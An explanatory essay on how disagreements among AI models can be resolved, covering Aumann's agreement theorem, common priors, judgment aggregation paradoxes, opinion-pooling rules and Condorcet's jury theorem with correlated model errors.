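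The result relies on a fact that Aaronson credits to the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose Bob says useful quantum computers have a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice, having heard this, replies that she thinks the chance is 90%. If they are ideal agents with a common prior, she should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she can't predict whether it will be above or below her own.

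The announcements therefore form a sequence in which each number is expected to equal the one before. When such a sequence stays between 0 and 1, the expected squares of its steps can't add up to more than 1/4. Each step adds at least δε² to that total as long as successive announcements differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, so this can continue for at most 1/(4δε²) steps. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the agents need at most about 250 announcements. Halving ε quadruples the limit.

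Two ideal agents with the same prior could never publicly foresee the direction of their disagreement, but people can. As Hanson points out in *We Can't Foresee*, if someone says it won't rain and you then say it will, you can be fairly sure that they won't reply with even more confidence in rain than you had. The same test would work on logs of models in group discussion. If you can reliably predict from one model's answer which side of it the next model's answer will fall on, the models are not exchanging information as Aumann's agents do.

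Aaronson's figure is a number of messages that is always enough, and some cases may need far fewer. The paper's only lower bound that covers every procedure is on the order of log(1/ε). For N agents who can message only some of the others, on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages suffice, where d is the most links a message must cross to get from one agent to another.

Agents can agree so quickly because their estimates only have to match, not be correct. Two agents who ignored their evidence and always said 1/2 would agree before exchanging a message. Finding the right answer can take much more communication. If each agent holds n bits of information and the answer is a random function of both agents' bits, they generally need to exchange on the order of n bits to estimate it even roughly.

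### Whether rational agents must share a prior

Aumann took the idea of a common prior from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. In 1995, the economist Stephen Morris used the theorem to argue against assuming common priors. He argued that if people had common priors, they could never publicly disagree about anything. Since seemingly rational people do so all the time, he concluded that the assumption must be missing something important about the world (quoted in Lederman 2014, *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*).

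Hanson and Tyler Cowen reply by asking where different priors come from. As Aaronson presents the argument, two people had the same prior until something first set them apart, and everything since then counts as a difference in experience. Far enough back, only their genes can explain the difference. But if you knew that you would hold the opposite opinion with different genes, how confident should you be in your own? Aaronson adds that, for all you know, your prior was switched with someone else's at birth.

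This argument is a good reason to distrust a prior you hold by accident, but it doesn't establish which prior you should adopt instead. Two people who accept it could still disagree about which influences were accidents and which made them better judges.

Lederman defends common priors in a different way, arguing that Morris needs to assume more than a common prior. Aumann's proof also assumes that four things are common knowledge: what the prior is, that both agents update on it correctly, that they know what they know, and that they learn only truths. Lederman shows that weakening any one of these assumptions can allow disagreement.

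One of Lederman's examples can be restated with a die roll. Alice learns whether the roll is 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6, and Bob learns whether it is low (1–3) or high (4–6). Alice always treats the die as fair. Bob does too when the roll is low, but when it is high, his prior makes a 5 four times as likely as any other number. Alice's credence that the roll is even is always 1/2 and Bob's is always 1/3, so their disagreement is common knowledge. If the roll is a 1, they have the same prior and both know it. But this is not common knowledge, because Bob can't exclude a 3, and if the roll were a 3, Alice couldn't exclude a 4, in which case their priors would differ.

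A prior that changes with the roll is contrived, but the example shows that a designer can't guarantee agreement just by giving two agents the same starting probabilities. Each agent also needs to know that their starting probabilities are the same, and to know that the other agent knows this.

### Whether anything is ever common knowledge

Aumann thought that if two people trust each other and tell each other their credences, those credences become common knowledge. Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, argues that people never achieve common knowledge. Suppose two perfect reasoners, Roman and Columba, are on a game show. They can see each other and a toy sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall. If both press a button and the mast is taller than 100 cm, they each win $1,000. It seems completely out in the open that the mast is tall enough.

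But a mast can look slightly taller to one person than to another. If it looks 300 cm tall to Roman, for all he knows it looks 299 cm tall to Columba. He knows that if it does, for all she knows it looks 298 cm tall to him. About 200 steps bring the height down to 100 cm. So a long enough statement of the form "Roman knows that Columba knows that Roman knows…" is false, and the height isn't common knowledge. One reply is that people sometimes know that something looks the same to both of them.

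Gaps this deep probably don't explain ordinary disagreements. In the card game, the second level was missing because Bob didn't know that Alice knew his credence, and that was enough to keep their credences different. Roman and Columba lack a level far beyond anything people consider in an argument. The problem is also smaller for software, because two programs reading a shared record get exactly the same digits.

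### Biased agents and limited computing power

Aumann doubted that the theorem disproves common priors, because people who respect each other's judgment may still suspect each other of systematic bias. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to Aumann that people may ignore information because it is unpleasant. They may also trust themselves too much. Aaronson mentions an often-cited study in which 94% of professors considered themselves better than their average colleague.

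Even unbiased agents make mistakes when they can't do all the calculations they need. Hanson calls agents who do their best with limited computing power "Bayesian wannabes", and shows that their disagreements can come from those limits rather than from differences in information. The restaurant bill is a disagreement of this kind, because both diners could see the total. An ideal agent makes no arithmetic mistakes and knows everything that follows from the evidence, so two ideal agents looking at the same bill could never get $43 and $45. They also couldn't disagree about whether a short function works when both can read the code.

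Aaronson proved that agents with limited computing power can imitate ideal ones so closely that a referee who saw their evidence and the whole conversation couldn't tell the difference. The computation required doesn't depend on how much the agents know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). If ε and δ are both 0.1, the exponent is on the order of a billion, and Aaronson accepts that the procedure is impractical. More recent protocols require only a form of calibration.

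### What a lasting disagreement reveals

If two agents still disagree when their credences are common knowledge, at least one of the theorem's conditions has failed. The agents may have different priors, one may have miscalculated, or each may wrongly suspect the other of bias. The disagreement alone doesn't show which condition failed or which agent is closer to the truth.

An observer should also be slow to call the agents irrational. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves that any finite conversation, "no matter how crazy it sounds", is rational in some context. Two agents could repeat 0.7 and 0.3 for twenty rounds while both reason perfectly, because they might be about to agree. To diagnose the disagreement, the observer has to know what evidence each agent had and how each used it, which is hard to find out about people. With AI agents, a designer can record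 the inputs, rerun the agents on the same evidence, and see whether they still disagree.

### Whether language models only appear to disagree

Konigsberg argues in the draft paper *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* that Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to language models because they have no beliefs. This would include copies of the same model, which might seem close to Aumann's ideal because they start out identical and can read each other's answers in full. A language model assigns probabilities to strings of text, while Aumann's agents assign them to states of the world. A model may write "The probability of rain tomorrow is 70%" because those words are a likely continuation of the prompt, without having given rain a probability of 0.7. In Konigsberg's view, a model that changes its answer after reading another model's has produced a new output from a new input without revising a belief.

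Konigsberg also argues that models lack private evidence. Two runs on the same prompt have the same information, and their answers differ because of random sampling. Different models have different training, but Konigsberg treats this as a difference in how they turn inputs into outputs, not in what they have observed. Conflicting outputs are therefore "pseudo-disagreement", which provides information about the models but gives nobody a reason to change their mind about the world. On this view, it is a mistake to consult a model for a second opinion or to treat agreement among three models as confirmation.

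Konigsberg is right that Aumann's theorem can't guarantee that language models will converge. Models can give inconsistent answers to two phrasings of the same question, which no ideal Bayesian would do. Even two models trained on the same text end up with different probabilities if their training starts from different random numbers. This is a clear case of the accident that Cowen and Hanson describe. Nobody has a reason to prefer either model unless tests show it is more accurate.

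But conflicting outputs can still be evidence about the world. Konigsberg grants that when models diverge widely, the question may be difficult or poorly specified, and calls this a fact about the question and the models' training. If models are wrong more often on the questions that divide them, though, a split changes the probability that a given answer is true. Shu's panel was right less often when it split 4–3, so someone who learns of such a split should be less confident in the panel's verdict on the code.

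A model's verdict can be evidence whether or not the model has beliefs. Konigsberg uses a thermometer to show that something can track the truth without having beliefs, and people rightly consult thermometers to find out how cold it is. A verdict is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose half of all functions work, and a model passes 80% of the working ones and 30% of the faulty ones. If it passes a function, the probability that the function works rises from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 0.73. If a second model with the same record and independent errors then rejects the function, the probability falls to about 0.43.

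Differences in training can also be differences in evidence. If one medical model was trained on reports of a rare side effect and another wasn't, their conflicting answers may reflect those reports, even though neither model can cite them. Models with the same information can also disagree usefully when one has worked out something the other missed. The seven models that split over the faulty function were Bayesian wannabes in this sense, since all of them could read the code but only three found the bug.

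Konigsberg's argument is strongest for repeated samples from one model. If you already know that a model passes a function in 70% of its runs, you learn nothing new about the function from another run. The 70% rate may itself be evidence, though, and you can learn it only by sampling. The argument also applies to models that are assigned sides. In every other case, a designer still needs the track record that Elga's rule requires, because Aumann's theorem provides no substitute for it.

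### The cost of agreement between people and AI systems

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) assumes that people and AI systems can hold a conversation like Aumann's and calculates how long it would take. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each agent estimates how well each possible situation meets each objective, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents must come within ε of one another on every objective with high probability. Nayebi does not assume a common prior.

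The main result is a lower bound. Nayebi proves that in some cases the agents must exchange at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε) bits

however rational they are and however much computing power they have. By this formula, doubling the number of objectives doubles the cost, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. The N² factor is less certain than the rest. In an earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), the proof adds up the bits that each pair of agents needs, but a central agent that collected everyone's reports and sent back a summary might need far fewer.

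Nayebi concludes that aligning AI with "all human values" is intractable and that developers should agree on a short list of objectives. The formula supports this only if the full list is enormous, for example with a separate objective for every possible situation. For five agents, ten objectives and an ε of 0.01, it gives about 1,660 bits (roughly 200 characters of text), up to a constant factor.

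Agents can need many more messages to reach agreement when their priors differ. Nayebi gives a procedure that always reaches agreement, using on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states. The first term comes from finding a common prior, and it can be large because thirty yes-or-no facts are enough to make D about a billion. Aaronson's bound has no such term because the agents in that model share a prior from the start. For one broad class of procedures, Nayebi proves a lower bound of MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν measures how far apart the priors were, so the bound doesn't depend on D when ν is zero.

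The guarantees are much weaker when agents have limited computing power. For two agents with a common prior, one objective and a very loose standard of agreement, Nayebi's upper bound on the number of computing steps exceeds the number of atoms in the universe, though agreement may take far fewer. A separate lower bound applies to agents that learn about each other's probabilities by sampling. If the agents differ only about a very rare situation, they may need an enormous number of samples to come across it. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating checks on the situations where a mistake would be most dangerous.

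The model assumes that agents are honest, that they update by Bayes' rule, and that each knows what kinds of information the others could have. Nayebi defends these idealisations by arguing that if agreement takes a lot of communication under ideal conditions, it can only be harder with real people and noisy messages. However, the lower bounds come from cases that Nayebi constructed to be hard, and real objectives may overlap in ways that make agreement easier. In a discussion of Nayebi's summary post, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, one reader suggested that training on ordinary text already supplies many of the bits needed. Nayebi replied that the bits still have to come from somewhere. The reader accepted this but noted that 30 trillion tokens of training text contain about 10¹⁵ bits, more than a network can store, and that some bits are much easier to obtain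 than others.

Agents can avoid much of this communication if they only have to agree on what to do, which Nayebi's framework also allows. Suppose again that shipping a bug is ten times as harmful as holding back good code. Shipping is then better only if the credence that the code works is above 10/11, or about 0.91. If one agent's credence is 0.3 and another's is 0.6, both will hold the code back, and they can do so without exchanging another message about who is right.

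## Combining several judgments into one

Two agents can agree to hold back code without agreeing on how likely it is to work. But a system often has to give reasons for its decision or pass several related findings to other programs. Its models then have to decide on a set of linked claims, and voting on each claim separately can produce contradictory conclusions. Judgment aggregation is the study of how to combine yes-or-no judgments on linked claims into one consistent set.

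### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three models check whether a function in a program is vulnerable to attack. All three use the same criterion, which is that the function is vulnerable if and only if outside input reaches it and it mishandles that input.

| | Outside input reaches it | It mishandles the input | It is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | yes | yes |
| Model B | yes | no | no |
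| Model C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each model's verdicts are consistent. According to Model B, an attacker can send the function bad input, but the function can handle it. According to Model C, bad input would break the function but can't reach it. A system that reported all three majority verdicts would still contradict itself, because it would accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them.

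In the discursive dilemma, a majority accepts each premise of an argument, but a majority also rejects the conclusion. Legal scholars first studied it in courts, where three judges may have to decide whether there was a contract, whether the defendant broke it, and so whether the defendant is liable. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a more extreme example. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety guard. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so two of the three accept each premise, but all three reject the conclusion.

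A majority vote on a single question can't cause this problem. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) proves that majority voting on several claims avoids it exactly when the rules linking the claims can be written as conditions on no more than two claims each. For example, "If the function mishandles its input, it needs a patch" links two claims. If majorities accept two claims, at least one model must accept both, so the two can't conflict. But three majorities may have no model in common, so the three accepted claims can conflict. The same thing happens when three models rank three patches and majorities prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

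### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can meet all of a short list of apparently reasonable conditions. Three of these concern how the rule treats the votes. Universal domain means that the rule accepts any combination of judgments, as long as each voter's own judgments are rational. Anonymity means that it doesn't matter who cast which votes. Systematicity means that the verdict on a claim depends only on the votes on that claim, and that the same pattern of votes produces the same verdict on any claim.

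The other conditions require the result to be as rational as each voter's judgments. For each claim, it must accept either the claim or its negation (completeness), but never both (consistency). It must also accept every claim under consideration that follows from the ones it accepts (deductive closure).

The three models above show why no rule can do all this. Anonymity and systematicity imply that only the number of votes counts. Three claims have two votes each: input reaches the function, the function mishandles it, and the function is not vulnerable. The rule must therefore accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, its conclusions are inconsistent. If it rejects them, completeness forces it to accept that the function is vulnerable. But that implies that input reaches the function, which the rule has rejected.

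We can extend the argument to any larger odd number of models by adding them in pairs, with one model in each pair answering yes to everything and the other answering no. With an even number, the votes for "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable" can tie, so the rule must accept both or neither. The proof doesn't depend on a threshold of one half, so requiring two thirds of the votes doesn't help either. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) reviews later versions of the theorem. In one, dropping anonymity but keeping the other conditions leaves only dictatorships, which always copy one fixed voter's judgments.

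Numerical estimates have the same problem. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. The first estimates €116,000 per worker and 25 million workers, the second €87,000 and 39 million, and the third €106,000 and 26 million. Each correctly multiplies the two figures to get the total. The median estimates are €106,000 and 26 million, which imply a total of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of the total is €2,900 billion. Averages don't match either, since they imply a total of €3,090 billion while the average estimate of the total is about €3,016 billion. Dietrich and List prove a similar impossibility theorem that covers such cases.

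### Ways out and what they cost

A system can vote on the premises and derive the conclusion. In the example, it would call the function vulnerable and could explain why, but it would overrule two of its three models on the final question. This rule gives up systematicity because it treats premises and conclusions differently. It also requires agreement on which claims are the premises. A model with evidence of a successful attack might reason backwards, from "it is vulnerable" to "outside input must reach it". The rule is also open to manipulation, since Model C could get its own verdict adopted by falsely reporting that the function handles its input well.

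Voting only on the conclusion gives "not vulnerable", which matches the majority verdict but leaves the system without an explanation, because Models B and C reach that verdict for different reasons and each rejects the other's reason. The result is incomplete because the system takes no position on the premises.

The two methods also have different error rates. Suppose each model judges each premise correctly 80% of the time and all errors are independent. If the function is vulnerable, voting on the premises detects this 80% of the time, and voting on the conclusion 70%. If only one premise is true, voting on the premises raises a false alarm 9% of the time, and voting on the conclusion 7%. So premise voting may suit a security check, where a missed vulnerability usually does more harm than a false alarm.

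The votes contain more information than either method uses. If each premise is as likely to be true as false beforehand, and the two are unrelated, a 2–1 vote for each justifies a credence of 0.8 in it. The function is then vulnerable with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, although most of the models said it wasn't. Under the same assumptions, the conclusion that all three employees rejected would have a probability of 0.8³, or about 0.51. If each model were right only 70% of the time, the probability that the function is vulnerable would fall to 0.49.

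The system can also vote on the claims in a fixed order, skipping any that earlier verdicts have settled. If it starts with the premises, it concludes that the function is vulnerable. If it starts with the conclusion, it decides that the function is not vulnerable. It then decides that input reaches the function, so it has to conclude that the function handles the input properly, which only Model B believes. Whoever chooses the order can therefore choose the verdict. A fixed order is easier to defend when some claims have better support than others, for example because a test has confirmed them.

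The system could instead choose the consistent set of judgments nearest to the models' own sets. Distance is usually measured as the Hamming distance, which *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) defines as the number of questions on which two sets differ. In the example, each model's set is at a total distance of 4 from the three models' sets, and rejecting everything is at a distance of 5, so the three models' sets tie. Minimising the largest distance to any one model gives the same tie. The method treats all claims alike, but it gives up the rule that the verdict on a claim depends only on votes on that claim. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) adds that aggregating judgments takes a lot of computation in general, although this matters little with three questions.

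Finally, a system can leave a claim undecided unless enough models agree on it. An irreducible conflict is a set of claims that can't all be true, but would stop conflicting if any one of them were removed. If the largest such set has k claims, requiring more than (k − 1)/k of the votes guarantees consistency. In the example k is 3, so a claim needs more than two thirds of the votes. Any three groups of that size share at least one model, so the system could contradict itself only if that model did. With three models this means unanimity, and the three in the example don't agree on any claim. With seven, five votes are enough. But if five models accept each premise and only three accept both, the system accepts the premises and leaves the conclusion undecided, which avoids a contradiction but isn't very helpful.

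A panel avoids the dilemma if its models can be lined up so that, on every claim, all the models that accept it are on one side of all those that reject it. The majority's judgments then match those of the middle model, which are consistent. Models that differ only in how suspicious they are might line up this way. Models B and C can't, because B is more suspicious than C about one premise and less suspicious about another.

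### When a system needs one consistent view

List argues for consistency on the practical ground that inconsistent judgments can't guide action. If one program reads "the function mishandles outside input" and starts a repair while another reads "not vulnerable" and releases the code, the system's actions conflict. A system that has to justify its decisions also needs reasons that support them.

A group's votes can become inconsistent over time. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, and then has to vote in September on whether to cut other spending. An AI assistant that takes a new vote among its models on each question could similarly contradict itself over a long project, even if every model stayed consistent.

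A record of the models' judgments can keep all three conflicting sets, each consistent in itself, without merging them. A report can also describe the conflict accurately and without contradiction, because its claims are about the votes: "Two of three models voted that outside input reaches the function, and two voted that it mishandles such input, but only one voted for both." To decide whether to patch the function, the system needs only the probability of 0.64 and how bad each mistake would be.

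### Averaging credences

Opinion pooling turns several credences into one. Linear pooling takes a weighted average. For two credences p₁ and p₂, with a weight w between 0 and 1, it gives

p = w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂

Averages of coherent credences are always coherent, as List notes, so linear pooling escapes the impossibility theorem. Suppose each yes in the table is a credence of 1 and each no a credence of 0. The averages are 2/3 for each premise and 1/3 for the conclusion. These are coherent because two claims can each be true two thirds of the time and both be true only one third of the time. The contradiction returns if the system then turns credences above one half into yes and those below it into no.

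Geometric pooling multiplies the credences, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1:

p = p₁ʷp₂¹⁻ʷ / (p₁ʷp₂¹⁻ʷ + (1 − p₁)ʷ(1 − p₂)¹⁻ʷ)

Geometric pooling has the advantage of giving the same result whether models update on new evidence before or after their credences are combined. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) calls this property external Bayesianity. Suppose two models give credences of 0.9 and 0.1 that a function is vulnerable, and a test then produces a result that is nine times as likely if the function is vulnerable as if it isn't. If the credences are combined before the test, averaging and geometric pooling with equal weights both give 0.5, which the test raises to 0.9. If the models update on the test first, their credences become about 0.99 and 0.5. Geometric pooling still gives 0.9, but the average is only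 0.74. A system that averages can therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence, depending on when it combines its models' credences.

Unlike averaging, geometric pooling also preserves independence. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of two premises, another assigns 0.1 to each, and both treat the premises as independent. Their probabilities that both premises are true are then 0.81 and 0.01. Averaging gives 0.5 for each premise and 0.41 for both together, but independence would require 0.25. Geometrically pooling the models' probabilities for all four combinations of true and false premises gives 0.25.

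This isn't always a fault in averaging. If one of the two models is right and nobody knows which, learning that one premise is true is evidence for the more confident model, and so makes the other premise more likely. Geometric pooling has its own defect, because its answer can depend on how the question is divided. Geometrically pooling only the two models' credences in the conclusion, 0.81 and 0.01, gives 0.17 instead of 0.25, whereas averaging gives 0.41 either way.

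### Why 0.9 and 0.8 can make 0.97

Suppose two models assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 to a function being vulnerable. The average is 0.85, and geometric pooling gives about 0.86. But if one estimate is based on the code and the other on crash reports, both figures may be wrong.

If both models started from a prior of 0.5, a credence of 0.9 means the first model's evidence is nine times as likely if the function is vulnerable as if it isn't. A credence of 0.8 means the second model's evidence is four times as likely. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given whether the function is vulnerable, together they are 36 times as likely, and the right credence is 36/37, or about 0.97.

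The prior matters as well. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the general formula for calibrated credences based on independent evidence and a common prior π:

combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π

o₁ and o₂ are the odds p/(1 − p) for each credence, and the last factor keeps the prior from being counted twice. With a prior of 0.1, the right credence is about 0.997. With a prior of 0.8, it is 0.9, because the second model's evidence has not moved its credence from the prior. With a prior of 0.95, both models' evidence counts against the claim, so the right credence is about 0.65, lower than either of theirs.

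The advice to "split the difference" with a peer can move someone's confidence in the wrong direction. Someone who is 0.9 confident in a claim and hears that an independent investigator is 0.8 confident should usually become more confident, not drop to 0.85. Elga's rule doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't require averaging. Kelly's case is different because his two peers, at 0.7 and 0.9, had the same evidence, and multiplying their odds would have counted it twice.

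Averaging is exactly right in other situations. Tammet and colleagues imagine a claim about "Cambridge" that could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, and the claim has a probability of 0.3 on one and 0.8 on the other, its overall probability is the average, 0.55. Geometric pooling is exactly right for some overconfident models with independent evidence. Suppose one model gives odds of 9 to 1 when it should have given 3 to 1, and another gives 4 to 1 when it should have given 2 to 1. The correct combined odds are 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.86, which is also the result of geometric pooling.

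A test of yes-or-no accuracy may not show which rule a system needs for combining judgments. Tammet and colleagues prove that for two credences, equal-weight averaging, equal-weight geometric pooling and multiplying the odds always give results on the same side of one half. The choice of rule matters at other thresholds, such as the 0.91 needed to ship code when a bug is ten times as harmful as a delay. Given credences of 0.9 and 0.8 that the code works, a system that averages them would hold the code back, while one that multiplies the odds would ship it.

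Designers rarely know in advance how much their models' evidence overlaps. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) therefore learns the weights for linear and log-odds pooling from language models' past forecasts. Log-odds pooling includes both geometric pooling and multiplication of the odds as special cases, so past results can help designers choose between them. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) accounts for correlations between models when combining their answers, and reports better results than standard methods on knowledge tests and a healthcare task.

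### What one number leaves out

A pooled credence of 0.5 may come from two unsure models, which probably need more evidence, or from one model at 0.9 and another at 0.1, in which case there may be a mistake to find.

Combining arguments into one number also loses track of which assumptions they share. Suppose one model argues that an attacker can edit a settings file and that this will crash the program. Another argues that an attacker can edit the same file and use it to read passwords. The two arguments rest on three independent assumptions, each with probability 0.8, so each argument holds with probability 0.64. If the arguments had no assumptions in common, the probability that at least one holds would be 0.87. Because both require the attacker to be able to edit the file, it is 0.77. Tammet and colleagues show that a system that keeps only this combined number can't correctly add a third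 argument, because the number doesn't record which assumptions the third shares with the first two. Keeping the list of assumptions solves the problem and lets a reviewer see that checking who can edit the file would test both arguments.

### Use in AI systems

Few researchers have applied judgment aggregation to the outputs of language models. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) finds that most multi-model systems rely on a majority vote, a judge or consensus, although social choice theory, the wider study of collective decisions, could inform their design. Slavkovik recommended judgment aggregation for artificial agents in 2016. Dietrich and List name combining AI agents' inputs as an application, but their results are mathematical.

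Social choice theory has had more influence on training. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey work on how developers combine people's preferences between model responses into a single reward score. They point out that combining preferences this way resolves conflicts between people but obscures how those conflicts were resolved. This related problem concerns which responses people prefer, not whether several models' factual claims are consistent.

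*Epistemically-Constrained Belief Harmonization*, a 2026 workshop paper by Kostka and Chudziak, tries to model disagreement between AI agents directly. Its agents move towards a shared target, but only as far as their information allows. In one scenario, an agent with outdated training can't distinguish between three of the four possible assessments of a new technology. After 30 rounds, it almost exactly matches the part of the target it can represent but still differs from the full target. Kostka and Chudziak conclude that the designer should give this agent better information instead of asking for more discussion. They ran the scenario on invented probabilities, so it is not yet known whether the method would work on the outputs of real models.

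In practice, even the choice between simple rules for combining scores can change the result. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal advice from language models, uses three models as graders and takes the median of their scores, so that one unusually strict or lenient grader can't decide the result. *DLawBench* compared the median with the average on 168,383 sets of three scores. On the two measures that required the most professional judgment, switching to the average would have changed more than half of the scores by over 0.05. However, a median can leave out the view of a grader who noticed something the others missed. A majority vote can do the same, as in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), where the majority outvoted the only judge to report conflicting evidence. *DLawBench* keeps each grader's scores as well as the median, so its designers can study the disagreements later.

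Larger panels would reduce the risk of contradiction if their members erred independently. Condorcet's jury theorem says that the majority in a large group of independent, fairly reliable voters is almost always right. Dietrich and List extend it to medians on several linked questions. As such a panel grows, its judgments approach the true answers, which cannot contradict one another. Dietrich and List call the theorem's assumptions very unrealistic, and independence is the doubtful one for language models.

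## Whether agreement between models is independent evidence

Condorcet's jury theorem is the usual reason for expecting a panel to be more reliable than its members. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published it in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters, n, choose between two answers, one of which is correct. If each voter is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

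P = Σ C(n, m) × pᵐ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ

The sum covers every m from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, m) is the number of ways to pick m voters out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly m voters are right. For seven voters who are each right 70% of the time, the terms for 4, 5, 6 and 7 right votes are 0.227, 0.318, 0.247 and 0.082, so the majority is right about 87% of the time. With three such voters the figure is 78%, and with 21 it is 97%.

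When each voter's probability p of being right is above one half, larger panels do better because two extra voters are more likely to correct a wrong majority than to overturn a right one. They can change the result only if the majority leads by one vote and both of them vote against it. The probability that they correct a wrong majority is proportional to (1 − p)p², and the probability that they overturn a right one is proportional to p(1 − p)². At p = 0.7, these expressions equal 0.147 and 0.063. If p is below one half, extra voters make the majority less likely to be right. With seven voters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 29% of the time.

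### Shared causes of error

Independence is hard to secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same ways of thinking. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security video. Most jurors will get that case wrong, and adding jurors won't help. Similarly, a false claim that appears all over the internet could lead models from different companies to the same wrong answer.

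Suppose each model is right 80% of the time on five questions out of six, but only 20% of the time on the sixth, which is misleading. Each model is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of seven such models is right 81% of the time, compared with 87% if each model had a 70% chance of being right on every question. No panel, however large, can do better than 83%, because adding models makes the wrong answer more likely to win on the misleading questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove more generally that, under realistic assumptions, larger groups are more reliable, but their reliability approaches a ceiling below certainty.

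### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes is how many independent voters would carry as much information as a panel whose errors are correlated. For a panel of k members it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two members' errors. The formula comes from comparing averages. The average of k correlated votes varies 1 + (k − 1)ρ times as much as the average of k independent ones, so it is only as steady as the average of a smaller independent panel. If ρ is 0, all k votes count in full. If ρ is 1, the panel is worth one vote. As k grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so a ρ of 0.25 limits any panel to four effective votes.

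Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 effective votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as the best single model (71.8%). In a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

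The result barely changed when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or raised the temperature. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and the effective number of votes fell to 1.94. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped. Simulated panels of ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on three sets of sentences, about twice as many as the models. But Kohli built those panels by drawing labels at random from the pooled human answers, which removes any tendency for particular people to make the same errors, so the real gap may be smaller.

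The effective number is a rough guide, because it depends only on how pairs of models behave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models in a panel fail at once. Two small panels, each with members A, B and C, illustrate the problem:

| | Wrong in panel 1 | Wrong in panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | A, B and C | nobody |
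| Question 2 | A | A and B |
| Question 3 | B | A and C |
| Question 4 | C | B and C |
| Majority is right on | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

In both panels, every model is wrong on half the questions, and every pair of models is wrong together on exactly one question, as independent models would be on average. So ρ is 0 and the formula gives each panel three effective votes, although one panel's majority is right three times as often as the other's. Real models also all fail on the same question more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems, about 2.5 times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations. A designer who has questions with known answers should therefore count joint failures directly.

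### Which models share their mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would also tend to pick those.

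On the HuggingFace questions, having the same maker added about 7 percentage points to the rate at which two models agreed on their errors, and having the same architecture added about 8. On Helm, having the same maker added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models. More accurate models therefore don't necessarily make a more independent panel, but because they make fewer mistakes, they may still fail together less often than weaker models whose errors are less alike.

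The overlap also affects grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, most models weaker than that one scored too high, because wrong answers they shared with it counted as correct.

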